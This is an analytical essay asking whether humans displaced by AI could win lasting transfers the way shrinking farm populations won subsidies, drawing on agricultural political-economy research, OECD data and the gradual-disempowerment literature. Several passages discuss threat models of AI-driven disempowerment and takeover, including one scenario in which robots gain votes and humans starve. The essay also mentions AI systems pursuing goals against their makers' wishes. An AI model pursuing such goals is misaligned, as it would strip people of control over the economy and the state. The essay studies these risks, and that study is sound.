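# Could Displaced Humans Win Transfers from an AI-Run Economy? The Argument from Farm Lobbies

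## The question, and the argument from farm lobbies

Governments have tended to tax farmers in poor countries, where farmers are often the majority, and to subsidise them in rich countries, where they are few. One would expect a majority to gain more from politics than a small minority, and Krueger (1996), in *Political Economy of Agricultural Policy*, took this pattern as the one question that sums up what is puzzling about farm policy. In 2023, farming, forestry and fishing employed 46 percent of workers in Africa and 5 percent in Europe, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

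The puzzle bears on what might happen to people whose labour artificial intelligence (AI) replaces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation. As AI takes people's place, humans could lose influence over all three step by step, without any sudden takeover. Farmers look like a counterexample, because rich economies stopped needing most of their farm labour, yet governments kept supporting the remaining farmers, in some countries far more than before. Whether the counterexample holds depends on why farmers did so well and whether people without paid work would be in a similar position.

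### The farm record

The broadest evidence comes from Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen (2013), in *Political Economy of Public Policies*, who used a World Bank database of 82 countries covering the years 1955 to 2010. Their basic measure is the nominal rate of assistance, the percentage by which government policy raises farmers' gross returns above what they would earn without it. Where policy lowers returns, the rate is negative. But a government can also hurt farmers by favouring industry, which bids for the same workers and capital. So Anderson and colleagues also compute a relative rate:

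relative rate = 100 × [(100 + *A*) / (100 + *M*) − 1]

Here *A* is the rate of assistance for tradable farm goods and *M* is the rate for other tradable goods. If a government raises farm returns by 20 percent and factory returns by 50 percent, the relative rate is 100 × (120/150 − 1), or −20 percent, so policy puts farmers at a relative disadvantage even though they receive a subsidy.

South Korea's relative rate rose most sharply, from an average of −13 percent in the 1960s to 42 percent in the 1970s, 126 percent in the 1980s and 180 percent in the 1990s. It then fell to 148 percent in the 2000s. Taiwan's rate rose from −4 to 63 percent over the same period, and India's rose from −51 percent to roughly zero by the 2000s.

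Much of what poor countries took from farmers was hard to see. Krueger was reporting on a World Bank study of 18 countries, which separated policies aimed at farming, such as export taxes, from policies that hurt farmers indirectly, such as an overvalued currency or tariffs on the manufactured goods they bought. In almost every country and year, the indirect policies cost farmers more. Colombia's coffee growers were arguably the most powerful political group in the country, yet they lost more than 30 percent to both kinds of policy combined, only about 8 percent of it through direct suppression of their prices. Like farm groups elsewhere, they lobbied over crop prices but not over the exchange rate.

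The pattern is less regular than its usual one-line summary suggests, and farmers' small numbers explain at best part of it. Krueger found that governments in developing countries taxed export crops while protecting crops that competed with imports. Colombian rice lost its protection once the country began to export it. South Korea switched from taxing farmers to subsidising them at about the time it became a large net importer of farm goods. Australia and New Zealand, rich countries that export a great deal of food, had policies that tended to disadvantage farming for most of the twentieth century. In the data of Anderson and colleagues, income per head and comparative advantage in farming together account for 59 percent of the variation in relative rates, but for only 42 percent among the high-income countries.

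The gap between rich and poor countries in how they treat farmers has also narrowed. Anderson and colleagues found that since the 1980s rich countries have favoured farmers less and poor countries have been less biased against them. The European Union's relative rate fell from 77 percent in the 1980s to 11 percent in 2005–10. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, measures support as a share of farmers' receipts. According to its *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025), that share fell among its members from 28 percent in 2000–02 to 13 percent in 2022–24.

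Measured in dollars, though, farm support is at a record high. The OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026) puts it at more than 950 billion US dollars for 2025 across 56 countries, nearly 15 percent above 2023 and growing faster than farm output. Some of this support comes from outside the rich countries. China provided about 44 percent of all positive support to producers in 2022–24. India and Argentina, by contrast, were still holding down the prices their farmers received.

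### Transfers, payers and the economy in question

A transfer is income that public policy moves to a group through payments, services, tax relief or raised prices. The payers are those whose income falls because of the transfer, even if they don't pay it directly. For example, people who buy bread pay for a tariff on imported wheat, though most of them will never know it. The OECD estimates that consumers in OECD countries transferred 77 billion dollars a year to farmers through higher prices in 2022–24, outside any government's budget.

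Leverage is a group's power to reward or harm those who decide on a transfer, through votes, money, work, refusal or force. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* recounts how Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. A strike gives leverage only while the employer still needs the strikers, so people whom AI has replaced can't gain leverage this way. Sympathy is the willingness to support a group that can neither reward nor harm the giver.

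Free-riding means sharing the benefit of a common effort while leaving the work or expense to others. If a tariff costs each shopper 20 dollars a year, a shopper who spends a week campaigning against it and wins saves 20 dollars a year, but so does everyone who stayed at home. Most people therefore don't campaign. A farmer whose neighbours are already paying for a lobbyist is also tempted to free-ride.

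An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make the main decisions, whoever owns it. The owner could be a single founder, a pension fund or a state. Lawyers have begun to think about what form such firms might take, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes one, the "A-corp".

In this economy, AI does most of the paid work and makes most of the business decisions, and most people earn little from labour. No country has such an economy today, but it could be prosperous. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* describes a version in which output grows fast while jobs disappear and a small class becomes enormously rich, so voters are angry at being excluded from a boom. This picture assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption the various accounts share. Applying the farm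 precedent to displaced humans requires the same assumption, because most people would still be living on wages if progress stalled early.

This picture leaves open who owns the AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues, against Kulveit and colleagues, that a small number of capital owners, executives and officials could keep power unless AI systems pursue their own goals against their makers' wishes. On that view, displaced people would be bargaining with other people.

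Transfers in an AI-run economy could also take forms that farm policy seldom uses. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* discusses a sovereign wealth fund, in which the government owns capital and hands out the dividends. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.) Epoch AI compares choosing among such schemes to the old argument over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps.

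### The argument in six premises

People who appeal to the farm precedent usually do so in a sentence. Spelled out, it comes to something like this:

1. The burden on each payer falls as the group that receives the transfer shrinks.
2. The payers are many and do not organise against the transfer.
3. The group is organised.
4. The group has votes that politicians want.
5. Transfers, once won, persist.
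6. Displaced humans in an AI-run economy would stand where farmers stand.

Therefore displaced humans could win transfers and keep them.

The first premise is partly arithmetic. Let each member of the group receive an amount *t*, let the group be a share *s* of all workers, and let the remaining workers split the cost equally. Each of them then pays *t* × *s*/(1 − *s*). With the employment shares above, giving every farm worker 1,000 dollars would cost each non-farm worker about 850 dollars in Africa and about 53 dollars in Europe, and few people will protest over 53 dollars.

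A shrinking group also loses votes, however, so the first premise is in tension with the fourth. Anderson and colleagues cite two theoretical studies in which, on plausible assumptions, the weaker opposition outweighs the lost votes. This can hardly hold at every group size, since a group with no members would face no opposition but would also receive no subsidy.

In premises 2 and 3, the logic of free-riding has opposite results for the two sides. The payers fail to act together because each has little at stake, while the farmers succeed, presumably because each has a great deal at stake. Organisation still has its limits, as the Colombian coffee growers found. Premise 5 concerns how long a subsidy lasts. A subsidy won at the height of a group's influence is worth much less if it lapses when that influence does, and the years that matter most for displaced humans come after their labour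 has lost its value.

The argument is also missing a step. Premises 1 to 5 describe farmers, and premise 6 applies that description to displaced humans, but the conclusion follows only if the features in premises 1 to 5 caused farm support. Krueger's findings on export crops and South Korea's timing might suggest that what mattered most was whether a country imported its food. If so, displaced humans could share all five features with farmers and still get no transfers.

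Premise 6 is an inference. Krueger wrote about farmers, as did Anderson and colleagues, and neither work covers people whom machines have displaced from the whole economy. Farmers own land and still grow the food, and the people who pay for their support are mostly fellow citizens with jobs. The premise holds only if these differences matter little or not at all.

The argument could also fail even if its conclusion is true. Displaced humans might receive transfers out of sympathy, without a lobby or any leverage, but in that case the farm precedent would not be a reason to expect them.

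### Three senses of "human minority"

Farmers in a rich country make up a small share of workers, produce a small share of output, and cast a small share of votes. Humans in an AI-run economy can be a minority by one of these measures but not by another, so "human minority" can mean three quite different things.

It can mean displaced workers among human voters, while automation is under way and only some people have lost their earnings. *How to Count AIs* addresses this situation when it suggests that redistribution could concentrate on those who lose their jobs to automation, while humans keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. But this minority grows. By the time AI does most of the paid work, the displaced are probably most of the electorate, which strengthens premise 4 and reverses premise 1. If four workers in five had lost their earnings and the remaining fifth had to make up the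 loss, the formula above gives a burden of 4*t* on each payer. The result is different if AI-run firms or their owners pay.

It can also mean humans among all the agents that produce and earn. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, used this sense in his interview with Robert Wiblin when he described a "small rump of legacy humans" who might have de facto ownership of a far larger machine economy. Here premise 1 looks good for humans, since supporting them would take a small share of a very large output. They may also still hold every vote. These two advantages are compatible, but a group that produces almost nothing and makes up the whole electorate is an odd sort of farm lobby.

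It can also mean humans among voters, if AI systems could vote. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes such a scenario as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. Robots gain legal rights, join the workforce as persons in their own right around 2030, and soon do most of the producing and consuming. Humans become "a minority class of consumers" and then "a minority of electoral constituents", with little political power even as a bloc. Landowners in more and more regions find solar panels more profitable than crops, and most people starve.

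The humans in that story are a minority of voters, which makes them more like farmers than displaced workers in an all-human electorate would be. Critch and Tsimerman assume without argument that a minority bloc fails to get what it wants. But Europe's farmers are also a minority bloc and have done rather well, so a reader who finds the story plausible needs a reason to think robots would treat a small group of voters worse than Europeans have treated their farmers.

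## Why farmers gained support as their numbers fell

Farms now account for about one percent of output in both the United States and the European Union. The US share was 0.8 percent in 2023, according to *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. The EU share was 1.2 percent in 2024, according to Eurostat's *Performance of the agricultural sector* (2025). Farms' share of US jobs fell from 4.4 percent in 1969 (White and Van Leuven, *USDA Reports Changes in Farm Employment over the Past 50 Years*) to 1.2 percent, or 2.6 million jobs, in 2022 (Kassel 2023, *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*).

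Support has not fallen in proportion to the number of farmers. In 2023–25, government policy supplied 17.4 percent of farmers' gross receipts in the EU and 13 percent in the UK, according to OECD figures in FarmingUK's *UK farmers receive less support than EU counterparts, OECD finds* (2026). A little over a quarter of this support came from tariffs and other trade measures that kept prices high, and the rest came from government payments. *Higher Federal Payments Won't Prevent Farm Income Decline* (Good, 2026) reports an official forecast of $43.6 billion in US direct payments for 2026, or roughly $16,800 for each farm job that Kassel counted. Direct payments don't include federal loans or crop insurance payouts, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Sector Income & Finances*.

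The OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2025* (2025) put support for farming across 54 countries at 842 billion dollars a year in 2022–24. Support had grown more slowly than the farm sector for decades, until a recent surge to a record reversed the trend. The OECD found that most of the increase in its member countries since 2023 came from government budgets and included a good deal of one-off disaster aid, while emerging economies mostly relied on measures that raise prices.

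The World Bank data behind the long-run comparisons express support as a percentage of free-market returns, whereas the OECD uses actual receipts. If an EU farmer takes in 100 euros, 17.40 of which come from policy, he would have taken in 82.60 without it, so his support is 21 percent on the World Bank's scale. Anderson and colleagues have data on 75 products, about eleven per country, which make up about 70 percent of the value of farm output, and they use what they call a "guesstimate" for the rest. They also leave out of the relative rate any payments that farmers receive regardless of what they produce. Western European governments moved towards such payments, and a steep rise in world food prices after 2005 also lowered measured support. The steep fall in the EU's relative rate since the 1980s therefore overstates how much European farmers lost.

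Support also varies widely between crops. Between 1985 and 2010, policy in high-income countries raised returns to rice growers by 352 percent on average, to sugar growers by 108 percent and to soybean growers by 5 percent. The number of farmers alone cannot explain these differences.

### A smaller burden on everyone else

The simplest explanation is that support became cheaper for each person paying for it. Each non-farmer pays *t* × *s*/(1 − *s*), where *t* is the payment per farmer and *s* is farmers' share of the population. A payment of 1,000 dollars to each farmer therefore costs everyone else 1,000 dollars each when farmers are 50 percent of the population, and about 20 dollars each when they are 2 percent. In the US, support of 16,800 dollars per farm job costs about 208 dollars for every job outside farming. At farming's 1969 share of jobs, the same support per farm job would have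 cost about 770 dollars for every job outside farming.

But a lower burden per payer doesn't by itself make a subsidy easier to pass. When the farm share falls from 50 to 2 percent, the number of payers nearly doubles and far fewer farmers are left to support the subsidy. Suppose each payer's opposition is proportional to what he pays. Total opposition is then proportional to the total bill, which shrinks in proportion to the number of farmers. A politician who expected the subsidy to lose him more support than it gained at 50 percent would still expect that at 2 percent.

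So the argument from cheapness works only if opposition grows faster than the burden, so that fifty people who lose $20 each oppose the transfer less in total than one person who loses $1,000. If opposition grows with the square of the burden, for instance, the opposition provoked per farmer is proportional to *t*² × *s*/(1 − *s*). For a given *t*, that is 49 times smaller when farmers' share is 2 percent than when it is 50 percent.

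One decent reason to think opposition behaves like this comes from the political scientist Anthony Downs, who argued in 1957 that voters have no reason to study a policy if the effort outweighs the money they could save. A voter who would find out why they lose 1,000 dollars a year to farmers probably wouldn't do so for 20. If ignorance protects the subsidy, better information should weaken it. Anderson and colleagues report work by Olper and Swinnen, who argued that mass media inform large groups most, and so should reduce farm support in rich countries and raise it in poor ones. Using the World Bank data, Olper and Swinnen found that the media substantially affected food policy.

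Another reason comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1983 model of pressure groups, one of the theories that set off the research on farm support, according to Swinnen (2009) in *Political Economy of Agricultural Distortions*. In Becker's model, one group spends money and effort to win a subsidy, and another to resist the tax that pays for it. The tax causes waste because people work less or buy less of whatever is taxed, and this waste rises faster than the tax rate. A heavy tax on a few people therefore wastes more than a light tax on many, and the few have a stronger motive to resist because they would avoid that waste as well as the tax. Becker concluded that groups that win subsidies tend to be small compared with the groups that pay for them. Success in his model depends on applying pressure better than the other side, so a poorly organised group can win against one that is organised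 even worse.

The low cost of a subsidy explains why few people object to it, but not why anyone proposes it. There are far fewer piano tuners than farmers, and a government could give them all a comfortable income for a few cents per taxpayer, yet no government seems to have considered it. Something other than low cost must have led governments to consider subsidizing farmers.

### What dearer food does to a poor and a rich economy

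Farmers in rich countries may have gained support partly because they have unusually much to gain from it. Anderson (1995), in *Lobbying incentives and the pattern of protection in rich and poor countries*, simulated two economies, one poor and agrarian, the other rich and industrial. In each, farming and industry produce internationally traded goods, and a third sector produces things that people don't trade across borders, such as haircuts. Each sector has its own capital and uses the other sectors' products as inputs. Anderson changed the price of farm goods relative to industrial goods, as a tariff or an export tax would, and calculated the effect on the real incomes of farmers, industrialists and others.

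In the poor economy, a policy that favours industry raises industrialists' incomes by a far larger proportion than it lowers farmers' incomes, because farmers are so numerous that each loses only a little. Cheap food also matters to workers there, who spend much of their income on it. In the rich economy, by contrast, higher food prices raise the incomes of farm households by a much larger proportion than they lower anyone else's. In an earlier version under the same title, Anderson (1993) noted that the untraded sector and the purchased inputs made these effects even more lopsided than in simpler models.

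A policy can raise American farmers' incomes substantially while transferring only a small share of national output. In its September forecast for 2026, the USDA Economic Research Service put farms' cash receipts at $540 billion and their net income at $158 billion. If policy raised the price of everything farms sell by 10 percent and their costs stayed the same, they would gain $54 billion, which is about a third of their net income but only about 0.2 percent of US output.

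Employers also now have less reason to oppose farm protection. Swinnen points out that when workers spend much of their pay on food, higher food prices push up wages, so owners of industrial capital oppose farm protection too. This opposition fades as food takes up a smaller share of household budgets. But the change is slow, and in rich countries it may be nearly complete. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, food made up 13.3 percent of American household spending in 2004 and 12.9 percent in 2024. Such a small decline can hardly explain the recent swings in direct payments to US farmers. Good reports that these payments, adjusted for inflation, fell from $57.7 billion in 2020 to $10.7 billion in 2024 and then rose to a forecast $43.6 billion.

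Anderson's simulation shows which groups have the most to gain from lobbying for a given policy, but not whether they lobbied or whether policymakers responded.

### Support for those who are falling behind

In a growing economy, incomes also tend to rise faster outside farming than in it. When farming pays badly, farmers look to politics for income, and it takes less government support to win their votes. Swinnen calls this explanation the relative income hypothesis and traces its formal versions to de Gorter and Tsur (1991) and to his own work with de Gorter (1993).

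Suppose a farmer earns 20,000 dollars, someone else earns 40,000, and each person's support for the government depends on the percentage change in his income. Moving 200 dollars from the second person to the first raises the farmer's income by 1 percent and lowers the other's by half a percent, so the government gains more support than it loses. It can keep gaining support this way until the two incomes are equal or the waste caused by the transfers cancels the gain. This argument holds even if farmers are numerous and unorganised.

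The hypothesis fits the rises and falls in farm support fairly well. In the data of Anderson and colleagues, average assistance in high-income countries fell from 46 percent in 1972 to 26 percent in 1974, when world food prices spiked. It reached 137 percent in 1987, after prices had slumped, and fell to 21 percent in the next price spike, in 2008. The number of farmers didn't rise and fall with it. But part of the pattern is mechanical. If a government holds domestic prices steady, measured assistance rises whenever world prices fall. Governments often do this, and on average only about half of a change in world prices reaches domestic markets within a year.

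American payments follow a similar pattern. Good reports that the government expects net farm income to fall by 11.8 percent in 2026, while direct payments rise by 51 percent after inflation. The Price Loss Coverage programme alone should pay out 6.8 billion dollars, up from 253 million the year before. Farmers are receiving help because their income has dropped, even though it would still be above its 2006–25 average. This fits a variant of the hypothesis that Anderson and colleagues attribute to Freund and Özden (2008) and Tovar (2009), in which people resent a loss more than they value an equal gain and governments respond accordingly.

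Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007) offer another explanation for the support declining industries receive. They argue that these industries lobby harder because they get to keep what they win. Suppose a farmer spends 100,000 dollars on a milking parlour that has no other use. Milk prices then fall, and the parlour earns only enough to justify an investment of 60,000 dollars. A subsidy worth up to 40,000 dollars will make this farmer better off without drawing anyone else into dairying, since a newcomer would still have to spend the full 100,000. In a growing industry, the parlour already earns enough to justify its cost, so the same subsidy would attract newcomers, who would produce more milk and drive down the price until the gain was gone.

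The evidence for this idea is weaker than it looks. As Swinnen recounts, Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud were modifying Grossman and Helpman's 1994 model, in which lobbies offer politicians contributions and politicians weigh these against the public's welfare. The original model did not predict that declining industries would win protection. Economists adjusted it to fit a pattern they already knew about, so its fit with that pattern is little evidence that the explanation is right.

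### Fewer farmers, better organised

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the usual source for the claim that small groups organise more easily. Members of a small group know one another and can shame those who don't contribute. A large group has to offer what Olson called selective incentives, benefits that only members receive. Anderson and colleagues give insurance and useful information as examples. A farmer may join a union for the cheap insurance, and the union can spend part of his dues on lobbying.

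The theory predicts that townspeople in poor countries will have more influence over farm policy than farmers. Townspeople live close together and can gather in the capital, while farmers are scattered along bad roads. As a country grows richer, its farmers become fewer and get telephones and better roads, so they can organise more easily.

But even rich countries have many farmers, and they don't always want the same things. At the end of the nineteenth century, the big grain growers of England, Germany and France wanted tariffs on grain, while many small farmers kept livestock and opposed them. In France, large and small farms had separate unions with ties to different political parties. According to Swinnen, Olper (2007) found less protection where inequality was greater. Olson's theory suggests the opposite, that farmers should do best where a few large farms dominate, since these have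 the most to gain and the fewest partners to coordinate.

Farmers also have allies in the companies that supply them and process their crops. These companies are few and large, so they find it easier to organise, and their share of the economy shrinks much more slowly than farming's. Kassel counted 22.1 million US jobs in farming, food and related industries, about eight times as many as on farms alone. Anderson and colleagues cite two studies, by Gawande and Hoekman (2006) and López (2008), which found that political contributions from such companies influenced US policy. In Europe, farm protection grew along with cooperatives that processed, stored and transported food. Food and supply companies are part of the "farm lobby" when they side with farmers, but they don't always do so, since some of them buy crops and want them cheap.

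Estimates of lobbying's influence fit poorly with this explanation. Goldberg and Maggi (1999) and Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000) fitted the Grossman–Helpman model to trade data and estimated that governments gave very little weight to lobbying and a great deal to national welfare. Swinnen says this surprised other researchers, several of whom then changed the model's assumptions to see whether lobbying would appear more important. These estimates cover trade protection in general. Direct tests on agriculture are scarce because few countries outside the US publish lobbying data, and two studies of the EU assumed from the start that farmers had a privileged position.

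### Votes, districts and regimes

Farmers are scattered across the countryside, which makes it hard for them to organise but can help them in elections. Under proportional representation, a group with 2 percent of the votes can decide about 2 percent of the seats. Where each district elects one member, farmers may decide the result in many rural districts despite being a tiny part of the national electorate. Anderson and colleagues therefore expect rich countries with district-based elections to distort farm markets more than those with proportional representation, other things being equal.

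Many countries also give rural areas more seats than their population would justify. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, elects as many US senators as California, with nearly 40 million. In Japan's 1972 general election, a vote in the most over-represented district counted for about five times as much as a vote in the most under-represented one. But over-representation helps farmers only to the extent that rural voters care about farming. Where farms provide 1.2 percent of jobs, farmers can be close to a majority in few districts. Their influence must depend on neighbours who earn their living indirectly from farms or who simply like farmers, or on elections close enough for a small group to decide.

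The best evidence that votes matter comes from Belgium, where Swinnen, Banerjee and de Gorter (2001) compared several extensions of the franchise over a long period. Agricultural protection increased when small farmers and tenants gained the vote in the early twentieth century, but it didn't change when women gained it, presumably because women in farming families and women in towns wanted opposite things. Belgium is only one country, but this comparison is more convincing than most. The early studies of democracy and farm protection compared different countries at a single time and found mixed and often weak effects.

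A later study by Olper, Falkowski and Swinnen used the World Bank data to follow countries as they changed regime. Anderson and colleagues report that it found policy turned in farmers' favour when a country became a democracy, but farm support didn't fall when a democracy became a dictatorship. This would make sense if votes help a group win support but aren't needed to keep it, though other explanations are possible.

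In some countries farmers gained support without meaningful votes. Stalin, Mao and Albania's Enver Hoxha taxed farmers heavily. But in the 1970s and 1980s, when their economies had grown richer, the Soviet Union under Brezhnev and most communist governments in Eastern Europe subsidised farmers. Competitive elections and independent farm lobbies can't have caused this, because these governments allowed neither.

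### Two explanations for one correlation

As farmers become a smaller share of the population, supporting them costs everyone else less, and they should also find it easier to organise. Both explanations predict that farm support will rise as the share falls. Swinnen calls this "observational equivalence" and warns that earlier studies lacked the data to tell the two explanations apart. The World Bank's larger dataset was supposed to help, but four years later Anderson and colleagues still called it a matter of debate whether easier organisation could explain major changes in farm policy.

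The two explanations can be separated because the burden per payer depends on farmers' share of the population, while free-riding depends on how many farmers there are. White and Van Leuven count nearly 4 million US farm jobs in 1969. The number has since fallen by about a third, to 2.6 million, while the share has fallen by almost three quarters. For a given payment per farm job, the cost to each payer also fell by almost three quarters. But 2.6 million people are far too many to know one another, and it is hard to see why they would find organising much easier than 4 million did. Better roads and telephones may have helped them organise, but they help the payers too.

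The communist cases and Olper's findings on inequality also support the cheapness explanation. But farmers' share of the workforce kept falling after the 1980s while rich countries' support for them declined, which cheapness alone would not predict. Overall, cheapness seems to have mattered more than organisation, but only by allowing other motives to take effect. Falling incomes are the most likely motive, and votes helped in at least some countries.

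Which explanation is right makes a large difference for people whose work AI has replaced. Under either one, though, a growing group of displaced people would at first lose support, because it would be both more expensive to support and harder to organise. This is an inference from the work on farmers, who gained support as their numbers fell.

The explanations lead to different predictions for a later period, if AI makes the economy much richer. A transfer could then become cheap again as a share of the payers' income, even though the group receiving it was enormous. If farmers won because supporting them was cheap, displaced people might do well then without ever building an effective lobby, provided that somebody with power had a reason to propose the transfer. But growth would not help if farmers won because they were organised, since a richer economy would not stop hundreds of millions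 of people from free-riding on one another.

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's argument suggests that people have more reason to lobby for a payment if newcomers can't qualify for it. For example, a payment reserved for people who had already trained as radiologists when AI took over radiology would attract no newcomers, so those who lobbied for it would keep what they won. A payment to anyone without a job gives each person less reason to lobby, because every further wave of automation adds claimants who compete for the same money.

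## The case that transfers end when human labour loses its value

Every explanation for farm support depends on the government responding to somebody's votes, money or anger. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments respond to people largely because they can't function without them, and that AI could end this dependence. If they are right, displaced humans can't count on the responsive government that farmers had when they won their subsidies.

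### What institutions need people for

People influence large institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because a state that ruins its workers soon harms itself. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more than voting, and that people underrate it because nobody has seen a society without it. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but even the worst relied on people, and those that failed to meet their people's basic needs eventually collapsed.

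The economy depends on people both as workers and as customers. In the US, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent of output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. A café can sell coffee because people have money to spend, and most of them have money because someone pays them to work. If AI did the work for less, wages would disappear, and so would most consumer spending unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale. Firms would then produce for whoever still had money. In the worst case, people could no longer outbid AI-run firms for land and energy.

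States need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this need pushed states to become more inclusive and responsive. A government has reason to build schools if it wants productive taxpayers, and to extend political rights if it wants a willing army. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a similar link for the twentieth century, when motors and electric communication let far more people earn a living by processing information for large organisations. The educated middle class that resulted may have helped democracy spread. AI can do many of the same jobs, so Myerson fears that fewer people will direct larger organisations.

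Governments also need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they have more reason to refuse if the government mistreats the people they come from. Tax offices rely on most people paying without being forced to. Even a dictator needs human guards, who might join a coup. If AI systems ran the surveillance, the weapons and the tax office, these checks would disappear.

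Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to bring about this outcome even if nobody wants it, because a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a state with a slower army or bureaucracy has to fear its rivals.

Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models whether the owners of AI would pay people simply to keep them as customers. In his model, the owners of modern technology, whom he calls oligarchs, hold all political power. People buy necessities first and add more sophisticated goods as they grow richer. AI has replaced all skilled workers, so everyone else lives on the same unskilled wage plus any basic income that the oligarchs choose to fund by taxing their own profits.

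Suppose each good sells for 1 dollar and costs 50 cents to make, and people earn 10 dollars, enough for the first ten goods. The maker of the twelfth good has no customers, so he would favour a profit tax of one third, which would pay for a basic income of 2 dollars and let everyone buy his product. The maker of the fifth good already sells to everyone and wants no tax. Saint-Paul finds that when the oligarchs set the tax rate by lobbying, the makers of necessities, such as the fifth good, win and there is no basic income.

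The model also gives little comfort to people whose labour is worth nothing. If each good sells for 1 dollar and costs *c* to make, people earn *l*, and the profit tax is *τ*, Saint-Paul's formula for the basic income comes to

*z* = *l* × *k* / (1 − *k*), where *k* = *τ*(1 − *c*)

Here *k* is the share of each dollar spent that comes back to people through the tax. They spend it again, part of it comes back again, and so on. The process starts from earnings, so if *l* is zero, there is nothing to recycle and *z* is zero too. Saint-Paul was studying AI that replaces only skilled workers, and his argument for keeping customers doesn't extend to a world in which AI replaces everyone.

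### How the vote could weaken

Displaced people would still have the vote, which *How to Count AIs* relies on as the remedy for political disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even explain existing law. They don't predict that governments will abolish elections, but citizens would find the results hard to understand or criticise, and reviewing an AI system's decisions might require another AI system. This needn't be a disaster, since a patient who follows a doctor's advice without understanding it can still get the treatment he wants if the doctor is on his side.

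The greater danger is that governments could ignore voters at little risk. The vote is formal power, which the law confers. It matters partly because voters also have real power, which comes from money, organisation or force. A government that cancels an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient police. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and policed the streets, the government would risk much less.

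Redistribution could even make the problem worse. Governments now depend on their citizens for taxes. If citizens lived on government payments, that dependence would reverse, and the government would have leverage over them. Farmers have never been this dependent as a group. Even in Europe, they get most of their receipts from selling food, whereas a displaced person with no savings might get all their income from the state.

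Still, people could lose influence without losing income. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people live well on dividends or a basic income but lose their say over where the economy is going. To conclude that transfers will end, one also has to assume that a state which no longer needs to pay people will eventually stop paying them.

### States that live on oil

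Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people either because they get a return in taxes or profits, or because people can affect who stays in power. AI that replaces labour removes the return. Even if parents always prefer human teachers, a government that gains nothing from an educated population has no financial reason to fund schools. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might also fall behind countries that didn't. Drago and Laine call the resulting incentive to neglect people the intelligence curse.

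The name comes from the "resource curse", in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Many of these countries are rentier states, which live on resource income and so depend little on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison. Rentier states are the closest thing to a real test of the thesis, because their governments get rich without needing most of their people to be productive.

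The results of this test are mixed. Drago and Laine's first example, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is a poor one because the country has been through long wars and most of its minerals are still in the ground. Those minerals are worth over 24 trillion dollars, and nearly three quarters of Congo's people lived on less than 2.15 dollars a day in 2024. Drago and Laine also use a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than 8,000 dollars per head between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

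Some versions of the argument ignore cases like Oman. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. For Oman, at least, that is very hard to square with one of the world's fastest declines in child mortality. Resource income evidently allows a government to neglect its people but doesn't force it to. (Gulf citizens are also a privileged minority among a largely foreign workforce, so their good fortune may not carry over to a whole population.)

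Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Norway had been a stable democracy with an efficient civil service for decades before it found oil, which seems to matter. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. This is encouraging, since much of the AI industry is in rich democracies.

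Yet Norway gets only about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil. It still needs Norwegians' work and taxes, so it can't show what a democracy does when it needs neither. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent from oil, but it wasn't a democracy to begin with. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of revenue that comes from companies. That share averaged 11.5 percent in OECD countries in 2022, so by that measure rich countries were still far from relying on AI for their revenue.

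Drago and Laine expect AI to be a stronger curse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives even an autocrat some reason to educate people for when it does, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. Both differences support their case, but they also mean that no rentier state has ever depended as little on its people as their thesis requires.

### Paying to prevent a revolt

Eibl and Hertog think that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. This idea draws heavily on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who set out in 2000 to explain why nineteenth-century European elites gave away so much money and power. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) restates their result that an elite redistributes exactly as much as it must to prevent a revolution.

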